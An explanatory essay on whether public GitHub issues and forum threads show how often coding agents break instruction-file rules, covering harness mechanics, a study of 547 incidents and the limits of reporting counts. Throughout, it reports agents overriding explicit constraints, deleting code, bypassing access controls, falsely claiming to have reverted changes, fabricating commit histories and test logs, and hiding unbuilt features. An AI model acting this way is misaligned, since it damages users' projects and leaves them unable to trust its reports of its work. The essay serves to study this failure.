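# Public issue trackers and forums as evidence on how often coding agents ignore rules

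## Instruction files, coding agents and the places where users report problems

A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands. Anthropic makes Claude Code, OpenAI makes Codex, and Cursor, a code editor designed around AI, has its own agent. Developers often keep a text file of standing rules in the project so that they don't have to explain in every session which commands to run or which directories to leave alone. Many have complained publicly that the agent broke those rules, in posts on GitHub (the site where most open-source projects keep their code), company forums and social media. Other people cite these posts as evidence that agents in general, or the newest model in particular, do not follow instructions. Judging that evidence requires knowing something about how a rule reaches the model.

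### The model and the harness

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a test. The software around it, which developers call the harness, does that work. Anthropic writes in its glossary, "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together in OpenAI's Codex. When a user asks for a fix to a failing test, for example, the harness puts the request into a prompt with other material and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run something, such as a command that lists a directory. For a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the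 user. So when a post describes an agent deleting a file, the model issued the tool call and the harness carried out the deletion.

Everyday usage blurs the distinction between the model and the harness. Lynch (2026), in *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?*, uses "agent" for the harness alone and compares it to a body with the model as its brain. Other people say "Claude" for the whole product. Someone who writes that Claude ignored a rule may mean the model or the harness, and often could not say which was at fault.

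### What an instruction file holds

The file of standing rules goes by several names. Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, while Codex and many other agents look for AGENTS.md, an open format. According to its website, AGENTS.md, the format is a README for agents, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. Cursor keeps rules in a project folder called .cursor/rules and accepts AGENTS.md as a simpler alternative. *I don't want AGENTS.md* (Sarajčić, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee's announcement on X of 18 September 2026 that Claude Code would from then on read AGENTS.md in folders with no CLAUDE.md.

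An invented file for a small web project might contain these lines:

- Use four-space indentation in Python files.
- Run `make test` before every commit.
- Never edit anything under `db/migrations/`.

The indentation rule is a style rule. It applies whenever the agent writes Python, and anyone can check it by looking at the code. Running the tests is a workflow rule, which applies once per commit (a saved set of changes). It is harder to check because the finished commit looks the same whether or not the agent ran the tests first, so checking requires a record of the session. The line about migrations is a prohibition. It matters only when a task gives the agent a reason to touch that directory, which may be once a month, but breaking it can damage a database.

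In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) took a census of 22,854 popular and recently active GitHub repositories (project folders with their full history) on 16 October 2026. He found an AGENTS.md, a CLAUDE.md or both at the top level of 26.3% of them. He treated each repository's files as one instruction set, and 98.2% of these sets contained at least one rule that an agent could break.

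The median set was 818 words long, and a tenth were longer than 3,010 words. On average, about half of a repository's statements were rules; the rest described the project or pointed to commands and documents. Most sets had all three kinds of rule in the invented example: 88.7% had rules about the code and related files, 85.4% had rules about the workflow, and 77.8% prohibited something. The most common specific subject was checking the work before declaring it done, which 49.7% of the sets required in some form. Only 3.5% of directives were vague, but 40.5% of repositories had at least one.

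Language models did the sorting in this census, and they agreed with the human reviewer a little over 80% of the time on whether something was a rule or a description. That is enough to support the claim that almost all instruction sets contain rules, but the finer percentages are less certain. The census also leaves out private company code, where a large share of agent use presumably happens.

### How the file reaches the model

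The harness delivers the file, and in the normal case it does so before the model sees the user's first request. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* and Bolin's article together give the sequence for Codex:

1. The harness looks in the user's home folder for a personal AGENTS.md, which applies to every project.
2. It goes to the top folder of the project and walks down to the folder where the user started the session, taking at most one instruction file from each folder on the way.
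3. It joins these files into one text, with the most general first, and stops adding files once the text reaches a size limit (32 KiB by default).
4. It assembles the opening messages of the prompt. A description of what the agent may read, write and run comes first, then any extra instructions from the user's settings, then the joined instruction files, then a note of the current folder and command shell.
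5. It adds the user's request at the end and sends everything to the model.

The size limit seldom matters for a single file, since even 3,010 words usually come to less than 32 KiB. The priority given to the rules may matter more. Each message in the prompt has a role, and the roles rank in the order system, developer, user, assistant. Codex sends the project's rules with the user role, so they rank equally with the user's request and below OpenAI's instructions. The rules also get further from the end of the prompt as a session goes on, because each new request includes the whole conversation so far. A rule placed just before the user's first message may be followed by a great deal of code and command output two hours later.

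Claude Code works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the harness loads every CLAUDE.md from the working folder and the folders above it, joins them, and delivers them as a user message after the system prompt, the instructions Anthropic writes. It loads files in subfolders only when the model opens something there. When the conversation nears the model's input limit, the harness replaces it with a summary, then rereads the main CLAUDE.md from disk so that the rules remain in the conversation.

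Cursor's *Rules* states that the contents of an applied rule go at the start of the model's context. The user can set a rule to apply always, when the agent judges it relevant, only for files that match a pattern, or only when the user mentions it by name. If a rule applies only when mentioned and the user never mentions it, the model never receives it, which is by design. If the harness should have delivered a rule but did not, that is a loading failure, and the model could not have obeyed the rule.

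The harness does not force the model to follow an instruction file once the text is in its context. Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that strict compliance is not guaranteed, especially where instructions are vague or conflict. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic points users to permissions and hooks, which are settings and small scripts that the harness applies regardless of the model's output. For example, a permission rule that denies edits under `db/migrations/` stops the model's edit tool from changing files in that folder, but the tool can still change them if the rule is only written in CLAUDE.md.

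Anthropic warns in advance that coding agents will sometimes break rules, so a broken rule is not a bug in the same sense as a crash. But Anthropic doesn't say how often this happens, and "sometimes" could mean one commit in ten thousand or one in five.

### Where the complaints go

Claude Code and Codex each have a public issue tracker on GitHub. Anyone with a free account can open an issue, which is a numbered post with a title and a description. Other users can comment or add a reaction, and the project's maintainers attach labels and eventually close the issue, with or without a fix. The tracker keeps the dates, authors' names, comments and often a reason for closing, which makes it the most convenient of these channels for research.

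Issue trackers mix bug reports with feature requests, documentation issues and other posts. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, first had to separate out the bug reports. It started from 6,051 closed issues with a bug label, and 3,864 remained after manual checks and the removal of duplicates.

Keyword searches can also return many irrelevant posts. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (Haque, 2026) searched the public channels of five tools for words such as "contrast" and "screen reader" and found 2,652 candidates. Three language models then read each candidate, and all three classified only 600 as real accessibility reports. The study did not look at ignored rules, but "ignored" and "rule" are at least as common in discussions of software as "contrast", so a raw count of search hits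 for them would mislead in the same way.

Cursor's users report most problems on the company's official forum rather than in the GitHub repository cursor/cursor, and Haque collected her Cursor material from the forum. Reports there have some structure. A 2025 thread titled *FALSE BUG*, for example, has fields for the steps that reproduce the problem, the expected behavior, the operating system and the exact version of Cursor. Staff also reply in the threads. In *AGENTS.md not automatically injected*, a staff member thanks a user for reproducing the fault in a simple project and for providing a Request ID, which identifies a particular exchange with the model, then says that the company has filed the problem internally.

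Reddit, Hacker News and X don't require any of this. Reddit has communities for different topics, including several for individual coding tools, and readers vote posts up or down. Hacker News, a discussion site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, also ranks links and their comment threads largely by votes. On X, short posts, often with screenshots, spread through reposts and the site's recommendations. Company employees read and sometimes answer posts on all three sites, but nobody is responsible for asking the author for a version number or marking duplicates.

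### What a report contains

In a good report, the owner of the invented project would quote the line "Never edit anything under `db/migrations/`", say that the agent rewrote a file in that folder while fixing an unrelated query, and name the model and the harness version. These details are enough for a reader to understand the complaint, and often enough to believe it.

A user's report usually lacks the full session log, the record of what the user and the agent wrote and did in one sitting. Claude Code saves this log on the user's machine by default, and Codex can save one too. But a log contains source code, command output and sometimes passwords, so a developer who works for a company has good reason not to post it. Without the log, a reader cannot tell whether the model received the rule, or whether the user had earlier said something that seemed to permit the agent's edit.

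Users usually leave the rest of the instruction file out of their reports as well. The file may contain another line that contradicts the quoted one, even if the quoted line looks unambiguous on its own. Anthropic says that when two instructions conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily.

Users who report that an agent broke a rule almost never say how many of their sessions went well. A project's owner may have run the agent two hundred times without incident. Users don't open issues when an agent follows an instruction, such as one to leave the migrations folder alone.

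### Rates, and the questions people ask

That last gap is the one that matters most for counting. A rule violation is an act by the agent that breaks an explicit rule which had reached the model. The violation rate is the number of such violations divided by the number of occasions on which the rule applied. The number underneath the division is the denominator. For the test rule it is the number of commits; other studies count sessions, or every single application of every rule, and the resulting rates are not interchangeable. The reporting rate is the share of violations that someone reports in public. Leaving aside duplicates and mistaken reports, the quantities combine like this:

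reports = occasions × violation rate × reporting rate

Suppose the test rule applied to a million commits last month. If agents broke it in 1% of them and users reported one violation in a thousand, the tracker would receive ten reports. It would also receive ten if agents broke the rule ten times as often, in 10% of commits, and users reported one violation in ten thousand.

People use the reports to judge how often agents break rules (the violation rate), whether the problem is getting worse, and which models break rules most often. A rising number of posts shows that the problem is getting worse only if it reflects a rising violation rate, rather than more commits or more willingness to complain. Comparing models requires that the users of each model be similar in how much they use it, what rules they write and how readily they post.

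## The case that the reports reveal a common failure

Many developers conclude from the complaints that agents break rules all the time, because so many people who have never met report the same failure. In these reports, the user gave the agent an explicit rule, the agent broke it, and often it then falsely described what it had done. The reports are good evidence that the failure is real and recurs in several tools, but much weaker evidence that it is frequent.

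### What users describe

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) quotes at length from issue #8549, which a developer opened on Claude Code's tracker on 30 September 2025. The developer was using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a live service on Cloudflare Workers, which runs customers' code on Cloudflare's servers. The developer told the agent, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed wrangler.toml, the file that tells Cloudflare how to run the service, and the service then failed to start. When the developer objected, the agent said that it had reverted the file and that `git diff`, which lists uncommitted changes, showed nothing, but the changes were still there. The agent had also added a library for Amazon's file storage without checking that it worked on Cloudflare. It didn't, and production went down until the developer rolled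 back to an earlier version.

The rule in this case is short, and anyone with the repository can check whether an existing file changed. The edit to wrangler.toml is somewhat ambiguous, because new code sometimes needs a new line in a configuration file and the agent may have counted that as adding. That ambiguity doesn't excuse the false claim about the revert. The developer seems to have put the rule in the request itself, so the model must have received it, but this also means the issue offers little evidence of how Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md.

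A later issue on the same tracker, *Model ignores CLAUDE.md instructions despite reading them at session start*, does concern an instruction file. In it, chrispicht quotes a rule never to launch several agents in parallel without asking first. (Claude Code can start further agents to work on parts of a task.) According to chrispicht, the agent read and acknowledged the file at the start of the session, but launched three agents at once when the session entered plan mode. The user rejected two, but all three had already started, and together they used about 27,000 tokens, the units of text a model processes.

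*Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules*, a thread on Cursor's forum, describes a user's experience with a version of Cursor from August 2025. The user's team had rules about what could go into a pull request, a set of changes submitted for review, so several of the user's Cursor rules said never to run a formatter or linter across the whole project. A linter checks code for style errors and likely mistakes, and its `--fix` option corrects them automatically. The agent kept running the linter with `--fix` across the project anyway, changing hundreds of files at a time.

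The author asked the agent why it had broken the rules and pasted the answer into the thread. The agent replied that its training pushed it to fix any problem on sight, that it treated the rules "as guidelines, not hard constraints", and that it had no fixed step for checking them before acting. The author took this as an admission of a fundamental flaw. But a model has no record of its own training, so such an answer is at best a plausible guess. Another Claude Code user, marlvinvu, lists this kind of explanation among the model's faults in *Opus 4.6 ignores document instructions, repeats failed solutions, and fabricates misleading self-diagnosis*.

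In the Cursor thread, someone who appears to be on the company's staff agrees that Claude tends not to follow rules properly, and suggests starting new chats more often and switching off irrelevant rules. The thread's author answers that the problem isn't specific to Claude, because OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok Code had similar issues. This comparison doesn't rule out a fault in the way Cursor delivered the rules, which would have produced the same pattern with all three models if the author ran them inside Cursor, as seems likely.

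OpenAI's Codex has its own harness, so a fault in Cursor can't explain reports about it. *Why does Codex repeat the same mistakes?*, a June 2026 thread on OpenAI's community forum, was written by a daily user with a codebase of more than 900,000 lines. The project is the backend of an AI product whose replies should come from a language model, so the user had told Codex more than twenty times not to add canned replies such as response templates or answers triggered by keywords. Codex would agree in conversation and later write the same mechanism under another name, such as "fallback handling" or a "guard block".

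Some other users were unconvinced. One called it a skill issue. Another maintained a project of about 750,000 lines without such trouble, and a third pointed out that Codex doesn't read a project's documents unless the user has it read them. The author then had Codex search the repository, and it found the constraint in several places, including the guidance for agents. Codex may not have loaded those files in every session, but the reminders in the chat did reach the model. A bigger problem is that applying the rule takes judgment, because some fallbacks are legitimate. The author later decided to restate the rule as a description of what the code should do, with a list of permitted exceptions and automated checks.

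In a second Codex thread from the same month, *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, LEFTERIS1 says that Codex stopped following simpler rules, such as "do not touch anything else" and "wait for approval before patching". Several people replied that they had seen the same thing. One had asked Codex to give a benchmark all the settings of another version, but Codex added only one or two and marked the rest as "planned". After the user said this was unacceptable, Codex eventually deleted the word "planned" from the documentation without building the missing features.

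Users of Google's tools make similar complaints. *Critical Bug Report* says that the models in Antigravity, Google's coding environment, removed working code despite an explicit instruction not to delete any. *Agent not follow hard constraint*, by a user of Gemini 3.1 Pro, describes agents that broke a firm rule about which tools to use and misreported it until the user caught them. Neither report gives much technical detail, and the second is by a user who says they are not a programmer.

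### The largest collection of incidents

A systematic collection of reports is more useful than a handful of dramatic posts, which anyone can find. Al Hasan and Biswas compiled the largest one that bears on agents breaking instructions. They began with 19 systems from recent benchmarks and surveys, then dropped six agent frameworks because their trackers mostly held interface bugs, setup errors and similar problems. That left 13 repositories with 16,586 issues.

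A vote among three language models reduced these issues to 789 candidates. The first author and two annotators then reviewed the candidates by hand and confirmed 547 as safety failures. They removed setup errors, feature requests that users had framed as safety concerns, and functional bugs with no operational impact. The study defines safety as freedom from unintended harm during ordinary use, which excludes deliberate attacks.

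To classify the incidents, the first author drew up a list of failure types from 185 research papers and extended it by coding 118 of the issues, having first taken out duplicates. The two annotators learned the scheme by labelling 100 issues together. They then labelled sets of 30 and 39 on their own, and the study compared their labels with the first author's using Cohen's kappa. This statistic corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

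κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The kappa scores were 0.93 and 1.00, where 0 means that two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 means that they always agree. The three then labelled the remaining issues independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

Those scores are very high, although they cover only 69 issues and the annotators had just trained on the scheme. They show that the annotators understood the labels in the same way, but not that the users' accounts were accurate, because all the annotators read the same accounts.

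An incident could receive several labels. Issue #8549, for instance, serves in the paper as an example of both constraint violation and deception. The most common labels were:

| Label | What it covers | Incidents | Share of 547 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | Breaking an explicit instruction from the user | 221 | 40.4% |
| Destructive operations | Permanently deleting code, data or system files without authorization | 134 | 24.5% |
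| Authorization bypass | Getting around access controls or leaving the permitted folder | 100 | 18.3% |
| Contextual forgetting | Losing track of the project's state and overriding earlier constraints | 89 | 16.3% |
| Deception | Saying that it did something, with no evidence that it did | 86 | 15.7% |
| Fabrication | Forging evidence, such as a test log | 53 | 9.7% |
| False assurance | Presenting flawed or unchecked work as sound | 50 | 9.1% |

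The paper uses "deception" to describe the agent's output and makes no claim about intent. The constraint-violation label covers instructions in the chat as well as rules in files, so the 221 incidents are not all failures to follow a file like CLAUDE.md.

The coders also graded the harm on a five-point scale for all 547 incidents, including those in which the agent broke no instruction. They rated 150 incidents critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, such as the loss of 3,000 lines of working code. They rated another 176 high, meaning severe damage that takes extensive manual work to repair. Together, these two groups make up nearly 60% of the incidents.

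The study's explanation of causes is less certain than its counts. The most common contributing factor, with 244 incidents, is "instruction prioritization failure", in which the agent puts its main task ahead of the user's constraints. In issue #7268, for example, a user told the agent to keep the existing architecture of a data collection layer. The agent rewrote it, the result crashed, and the agent then invented a history of commits to explain the crash. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute such failures to the model's internal attention mechanism, which nobody can observe by reading a GitHub issue. They also examined 15 incidents to separate faults in the model from faults in the software around it, called the harness. Nine appeared to come from the model and six from the harness, but they call this split preliminary.

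### The argument from convergence

The main reason to take the reports at face value is that many of them describe the same fairly specific sequence, in which the agent acknowledges the rule, breaks it during the work, and then misstates what it did. A common weakness in the agents explains this similarity better than unrelated user errors, which should produce complaints that vary a great deal.

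This part of the argument is strong even if most of the reports are mistaken. Suppose a skeptic believes that 90% of reported violations are mistaken, for example because the user wrote a vague rule or misread the agent's changes. The skeptic should still expect about 22 of the 221 constraint violations in the corpus to be real. If the mistakes are independent of each other, the chance that all 221 are mistaken is 0.9²²¹, or less than one in ten billion.

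Similar complaints about Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity also support the case for a common failure, because different companies build these tools with different models. A bug in one harness could produce many false complaints about one tool, but it couldn't explain the complaints about all three. The remaining explanations are something the models share or something their users share, such as a habit of writing conflicting rules.

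The details in the reports are a further reason to believe them. Issue #8549 gives the file, the library and the error message. chrispicht quotes the rule and counts the agents. A reader can't verify these details without access to the project, but a developer would probably have read them off a screen and had little reason to invent them.

Supporters of the face-value reading add that the visible complaints must be a small part of the total, because filing an issue takes work. Claude Code's form, as marlvinvu's report shows, has the user confirm that they searched for existing reports and left out passwords and other sensitive data, then choose a type of problem and describe the request. One of the types is "Claude ignored my instructions or configuration", so Anthropic evidently expects to receive this complaint. A commenter in *Claude Code CLI was broken*, a Hacker News thread, lists several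 faults and says that they haven't reported any of them on GitHub and don't intend to. The commenter explains that developers who care about such faults tend not to care enough about AI tools to spend their own time reporting them.

Other violations go unreported because nobody notices them. If an agent skips the tests before a commit and the code happens to work, the user may never find out. According to Al Hasan and Biswas, public repositories probably also underrepresent incidents at companies and incidents that teams resolve internally.

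The companies don't dispute that the failure exists. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code warns that a bloated CLAUDE.md will cause Claude to ignore the user's instructions, and says that if Claude keeps breaking a rule, the file is probably too long. Users' complaints about Claude Code have also been right before. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that three engineering missteps had caused a drop in performance that users had complained about. Anthropic traced the forgetfulness and odd tool choices they described to a bug. Those complaints were more about the quality of the work than about broken rules, but they show that a wave of complaints can reflect a real fault before the company has found it.

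Al Hasan and Biswas also cite a precedent from safety-critical industries, which keep databases of incident reports and use them to find hazards that nobody had anticipated. Investigators can learn from such a database that a certain valve sticks, and how, even if they don't know how many valves work properly. Issue trackers can be used in the same way to find failures in coding agents.

### How far the argument goes

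The calculation about the skeptic assumed that the mistakes were independent, and some of them probably aren't. A single harness bug can mislead hundreds of users, and so can a common misunderstanding about where rules belong. In *Codex not processing root level Agent.md*, a user complains that Codex opens the project's instruction file but follows none of it. The file had the wrong name, and Codex followed the instructions once the user renamed it AGENTS.md. If many people made the same mistake, their reports would agree and still contain no rule violations. This problem matters less for instructions that users typed into the chat, as in issue #8549, because those reached the model.

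The corpus also covers few coding agents. Most of its 13 repositories hold language models, such as Code Llama and StarCoder, rather than agents, and Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI are all missing. Al Hasan and Biswas don't break the incidents down by repository, but they say a few actively developed tools, such as Claude Code, account for most of them. All nineteen issues they cite individually come from Claude Code's tracker. The evidence that the failure recurs across tools therefore comes largely from forum threads like the ones above, which nobody has sampled or categorized as carefully.

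The reports are also incomplete. Few users post a full session log, and according to Al Hasan and Biswas, users often leave out even the exact prompt.

The figure of 221 undercounts complaints about ignored instructions, probably by a wide margin. The study set out to find safety failures, and its reviewers excluded functional bugs with no operational impact. They would most likely have excluded a complaint that the agent kept using tabs where CLAUDE.md required spaces. The filter also favored precision over recall, which reduces the number of irrelevant issues but misses some relevant ones. This selection helps explain why so many of the incidents are severe, since the study looked for harm in trackers where people mostly post when something has gone badly wrong.

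Of the reported incidents that passed the filter, 40.4% involved a broken instruction. That isn't a violation rate, because the corpus has no record of the sessions that went well. Dividing those 221 incidents by all 16,586 issues gives 1.3%, which has the same problem, since the denominator is still posts on a tracker. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate how likely an agent is to fail at a given task. Their data therefore can't support the word "routinely" when they write elsewhere that agents "routinely" overwrite or delete files that a project needs.

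Convergence has the same limitation, because the calculation about the skeptic gives the same answer whether the 221 reports came from a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million. More reports would make it even more certain that the failure exists, but they wouldn't show how common it is. If most of the reports are accurate, underreporting makes 221 roughly a minimum, but the true total could be ten times or ten thousand times higher.

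Some of the complaints give a rough idea of how often violations happen, and the frequency varies a lot. *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules* says that Claude normally follows the rules and is "usually great". One of the people who agreed with LEFTERIS1 had used Codex daily for months without having the problem until the previous week. But marlvinvu asked Claude to reread the same document four or five times, and the user who started the first Codex thread lost count after more than twenty reminders. It could be that nearly every user sees an occasional violation, but these accounts fit equally well if most users rarely see one and a minority, perhaps those with very large projects or long sessions, see them constantly.

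## The case that the reports mostly show who complains

A skeptic can accept that every one of these incidents happened and still doubt that agents break rules often. The skeptic can argue that the number of reports depends mainly on how many people use the agents and how readily they post, so a popular product's tracker will fill with complaints at almost any violation rate. The skeptic is right that the reports can't show how frequent violations are, which also means they can't show that violations are rare.

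### What a count can show

The number of reports equals the number of times a rule applies, multiplied by the violation rate and by the share of violations that users report. Very different violation rates can therefore produce the same number of reports. In a hypothetical example, a rule applies 10 million times in each of two months, and agents break it 100,000 times in the first month and a million times in the second. If users report 0.1% of the violations in the first month and 0.01% in the second, the tracker receives 100 reports in each.

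Better information about the reports wouldn't settle which month it was. Suppose that all 100 reports are accurate, that each describes a separate violation, and that there were exactly 10 million occasions. Dividing 100 by 10 million gives 0.001%, which is the violation rate multiplied by the reporting rate. The reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so the violation rate must be at least 0.001%, but it could be anything from there up to 100%, because for every value in that range some reporting rate produces exactly 100 reports. A thousand reports would raise the minimum to 0.01% and leave the maximum at 100%.

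A skeptic who argues that a few thousand complaints from millions of sessions prove the agents reliable also assumes that users report a substantial share of violations. If users report only one in 100,000, the same complaints are compatible with agents that break rules constantly.

### How a violation becomes a report

Before a violation leads to a post, the user has to notice it, mind it, blame the agent for it, know where to report it and take the trouble to do so. The reporting rate is the product of the shares of violations that get through each step. The table uses invented percentages to show how months A and B could both end in 100 reports.

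| Step | Month A: share passing | Violations left | Month B: share passing | Violations left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks the rule | | 100,000 | | 1,000,000 |
| The user notices | 50% | 50,000 | 20% | 200,000 |
| The user minds | 40% | 20,000 | 20% | 40,000 |
| The user blames the agent | 50% | 10,000 | 25% | 10,000 |
| The user knows where to report it | 20% | 2,000 | 20% | 2,000 |
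| The user posts | 5% | 100 | 5% | 100 |

Each step differs by at most a factor of 2.5 between the months, but together these differences hide a tenfold gap in the violation rate.

Users can't report failures they don't notice. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who had Claude Code set up a development dataset on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without warning the developer, who found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. Their account mentions no rule about cost, so this probably wasn't a rule violation, but a violation can go unnoticed in the same way. Reports therefore overrepresent violations that are easy to see and users who read an agent's changes closely.

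Users fix many of the violations they do notice without reporting them. A developer who finds tabs where the instruction file requires spaces will probably run a formatter and carry on. This lowers the number of reports and makes the reported violations worse on average than the unreported ones.

How users assign blame can raise or lower the count. Some will decide that their own wording was at fault and post nothing. Others will blame the model for ignoring a rule that the harness never loaded, which adds a report without a violation. Mistaken reports can be a large share of the total even among technical users. *IssueLighter* (2026), a paper on detecting invalid issues, cites research on deep learning compilers, which translate neural networks into code for particular hardware. In that research, 41.7% of the reports were false positives.

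Medical researchers have studied the last two steps for decades, because doctors and pharmacists often fail to report side effects. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, reviewed 65 studies of the reasons. In 86.2% of the studies, one reason was what the reviewers call ignorance, which includes not recognizing a reaction and not knowing where or how to report it. Lethargy, meaning procrastination or a lack of time or interest, was a reason in 84.6%. The professionals' age, sex and experience made little difference compared with what they knew and thought about reporting.

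It's hard to say whether developers are more or less likely to report than doctors. Health professionals may have had training in reporting, and some regard it as part of the job. Developers have no such duty, but many already spend the day on GitHub and know how to open an issue.

### What inflates the count

Users can also report the same violation more than once. *Claude Code Issue Tracker* (azkore, 2026) analyzes the tracker as of 14 March 2026. Claude did the research and writing, as azkore discloses, but the data are public. Users had filed 32,769 issues in about 13 months, and 10,069 of them (31%) were closed with a duplicate label.

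The tracker's automation may encourage some of this repetition. One bot, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares each new issue with existing ones and posts a comment listing possible duplicates. Another closes the issue three days later unless its author gives that comment a thumbs-down. A third locks the issue to new comments seven days after that. Users who still have the problem may then file it again, and the first bot can match the new issue to the locked one. azkore's examples of this cycle are session-naming bugs rather than broken rules, and azkore doesn't count how many users refiled.

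Subtracting that 31% could undercount violations, however, because "duplicate" can mean a second report of the same fault or of the same incident. Two people who report the same crash have found one fault, so a maintainer is right to merge their issues. But if agents at two companies each edit a forbidden folder, there are two violations, even though a bot might well match the reports. Only repeated reports of a single incident inflate a count of violations. Before drawing up their categories, Al Hasan and Biswas removed issues that maintainers had tagged as duplicates and issues that their annotators traced to the same incident. The first removal may have discarded some separate violations.

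A "same here" comment could mean that the commenter saw another violation, had a different problem or simply agrees. On Claude Code's tracker, ten thumbs-up exempt an issue from some automatic closures, so popular complaints are overrepresented among the open issues.

Changes to GitHub can also affect the number of reports. According to GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026), the site began suggesting up to three possible duplicates in June 2026 while a user fills in the issue form. If this works, trackers will receive fewer issues even if the agents behave the same way.

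The reason an issue was closed doesn't reliably show whether the report was true. Among the accessibility reports that Haque collected, only 11.3% of the closed Claude Code issues were marked "completed". But automated accounts had closed 73.8% of all the Claude Code reports, with a median delay of 29.4 days. A report that a bot closed for inactivity may have been accurate.

Coding agents can also write the complaints. Issue #8549, about the broken Cloudflare service, refers to its author in the third person. It says "User explicitly instructed" the agent not to change existing code, and "Claude proceeded to modify configuration files anyway". An agent might write this way if its user told it to file a bug report, though some people also write them like this. If the agent wrote this one, the account of its false statements would come partly from the agent itself.

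Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, measured how common AI involvement is in bug reports generally. They used language models to classify 120,918 reports from 101 open-source projects, and human reviewers settled cases where two models disagreed. Reports counted as AI-involved if AI found the bug, if AI helped a person with a bug they had encountered, or if a maintainer suspected that AI wrote the report. The share of AI-involved reports rose from 0.7% in 2024 to 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

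Even if none of the AI-involved reports in that quarter would have existed without AI, they added only about 9% to the rest. The share is probably higher on the trackers for coding agents, where every user has an agent. Liu and colleagues left out projects with more than 4,000 issues in their study period, which excludes Claude Code. They also had to count a report as not AI-involved when nothing in the discussion indicated AI use.

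Their findings on quality matter more for judging individual reports. AI-involved reports tended to be more complete than others but weren't necessarily more valid. The odds that maintainers confirmed a bug were 2.25 times as high when AI had helped to reproduce it and 1.42 times as high when AI had helped to diagnose it, but help with writing the report wasn't associated with higher odds. Maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, the code or steps meant to trigger a bug, compared with 5.14% of the others. These findings weaken the argument that specific details make complaints about coding agents credible. An agent can add file names and error messages to a report with almost no effort from the user.

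### Drug reactions and aviation incidents

Other fields have relied on voluntary reports for much longer and have worked out what such reports can show. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm after the use of drugs, vaccines and other products. In March 2026 it began moving them into a single database that the public can search, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The FDA cautions that the reports are unverified, that many are duplicates or incomplete, and that they can't be used to estimate how often an event occurs.

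For medical devices, the FDA goes further, saying in *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience* that reports alone can't establish the rate of an event, show whether the rate has changed or compare the rates of two devices. People use GitHub issues to answer the same three questions about coding agents. *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) says that users of the new database have to acknowledge a nearly identical warning before they see any data. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* gives some of the reasons. A product may get more reports because more people use it, and the FDA thinks better reporting is the likely cause of increases in the total number of reports.

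The FDA's cautions don't all apply equally to coding agents. A patient who falls ill after taking a drug may be suffering from the underlying disease, so it is hard to blame the drug. When a file changes during an agent's session, the cause is usually much clearer. The missing denominator is equally serious in both cases.

Aviation's equivalent is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA runs it, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it. The FAA says that the reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends", because people may not know about the system, may judge an incident too minor to report, or may belong to a part of the industry where fewer people file reports. It also warns that honest reporters get facts wrong. Even senior pilots' estimates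 of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight data recorder. A coding agent's session log provides a similar record, but few users post one.

Figures in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* show why trends in report counts can mislead. The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, a 22-fold increase, but flying did not become 22 times as dangerous. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic and there were far fewer flights on which anything could go wrong.

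Pilots also have an incentive to report. If they break a rule inadvertently and report it to NASA within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, provided they meet a few other conditions. Many pilots who file reports are therefore partly admitting their own mistakes, whereas a developer who opens an issue is blaming the agent. Both may leave out details that make them look bad. The FAA acknowledges that some reporters write to play down their own fault, and a developer might not mention having told the agent to "just fix everything".

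Researchers have measured what share of drug reactions gets reported, but there are no such measurements for problems with coding agents. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies had found drug reactions through intensive data collection and checked how many had also reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not.

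That figure varied too much between studies for analysts to estimate the number of reactions by multiplying the number of reports by about 17. In the middle half of the studies, it ranged from 82% to 98%, so between 2% and 18% of reactions were reported. A hundred reports could therefore represent anywhere from about 560 to 5,000 reactions, and the other half of the studies fell outside that range.

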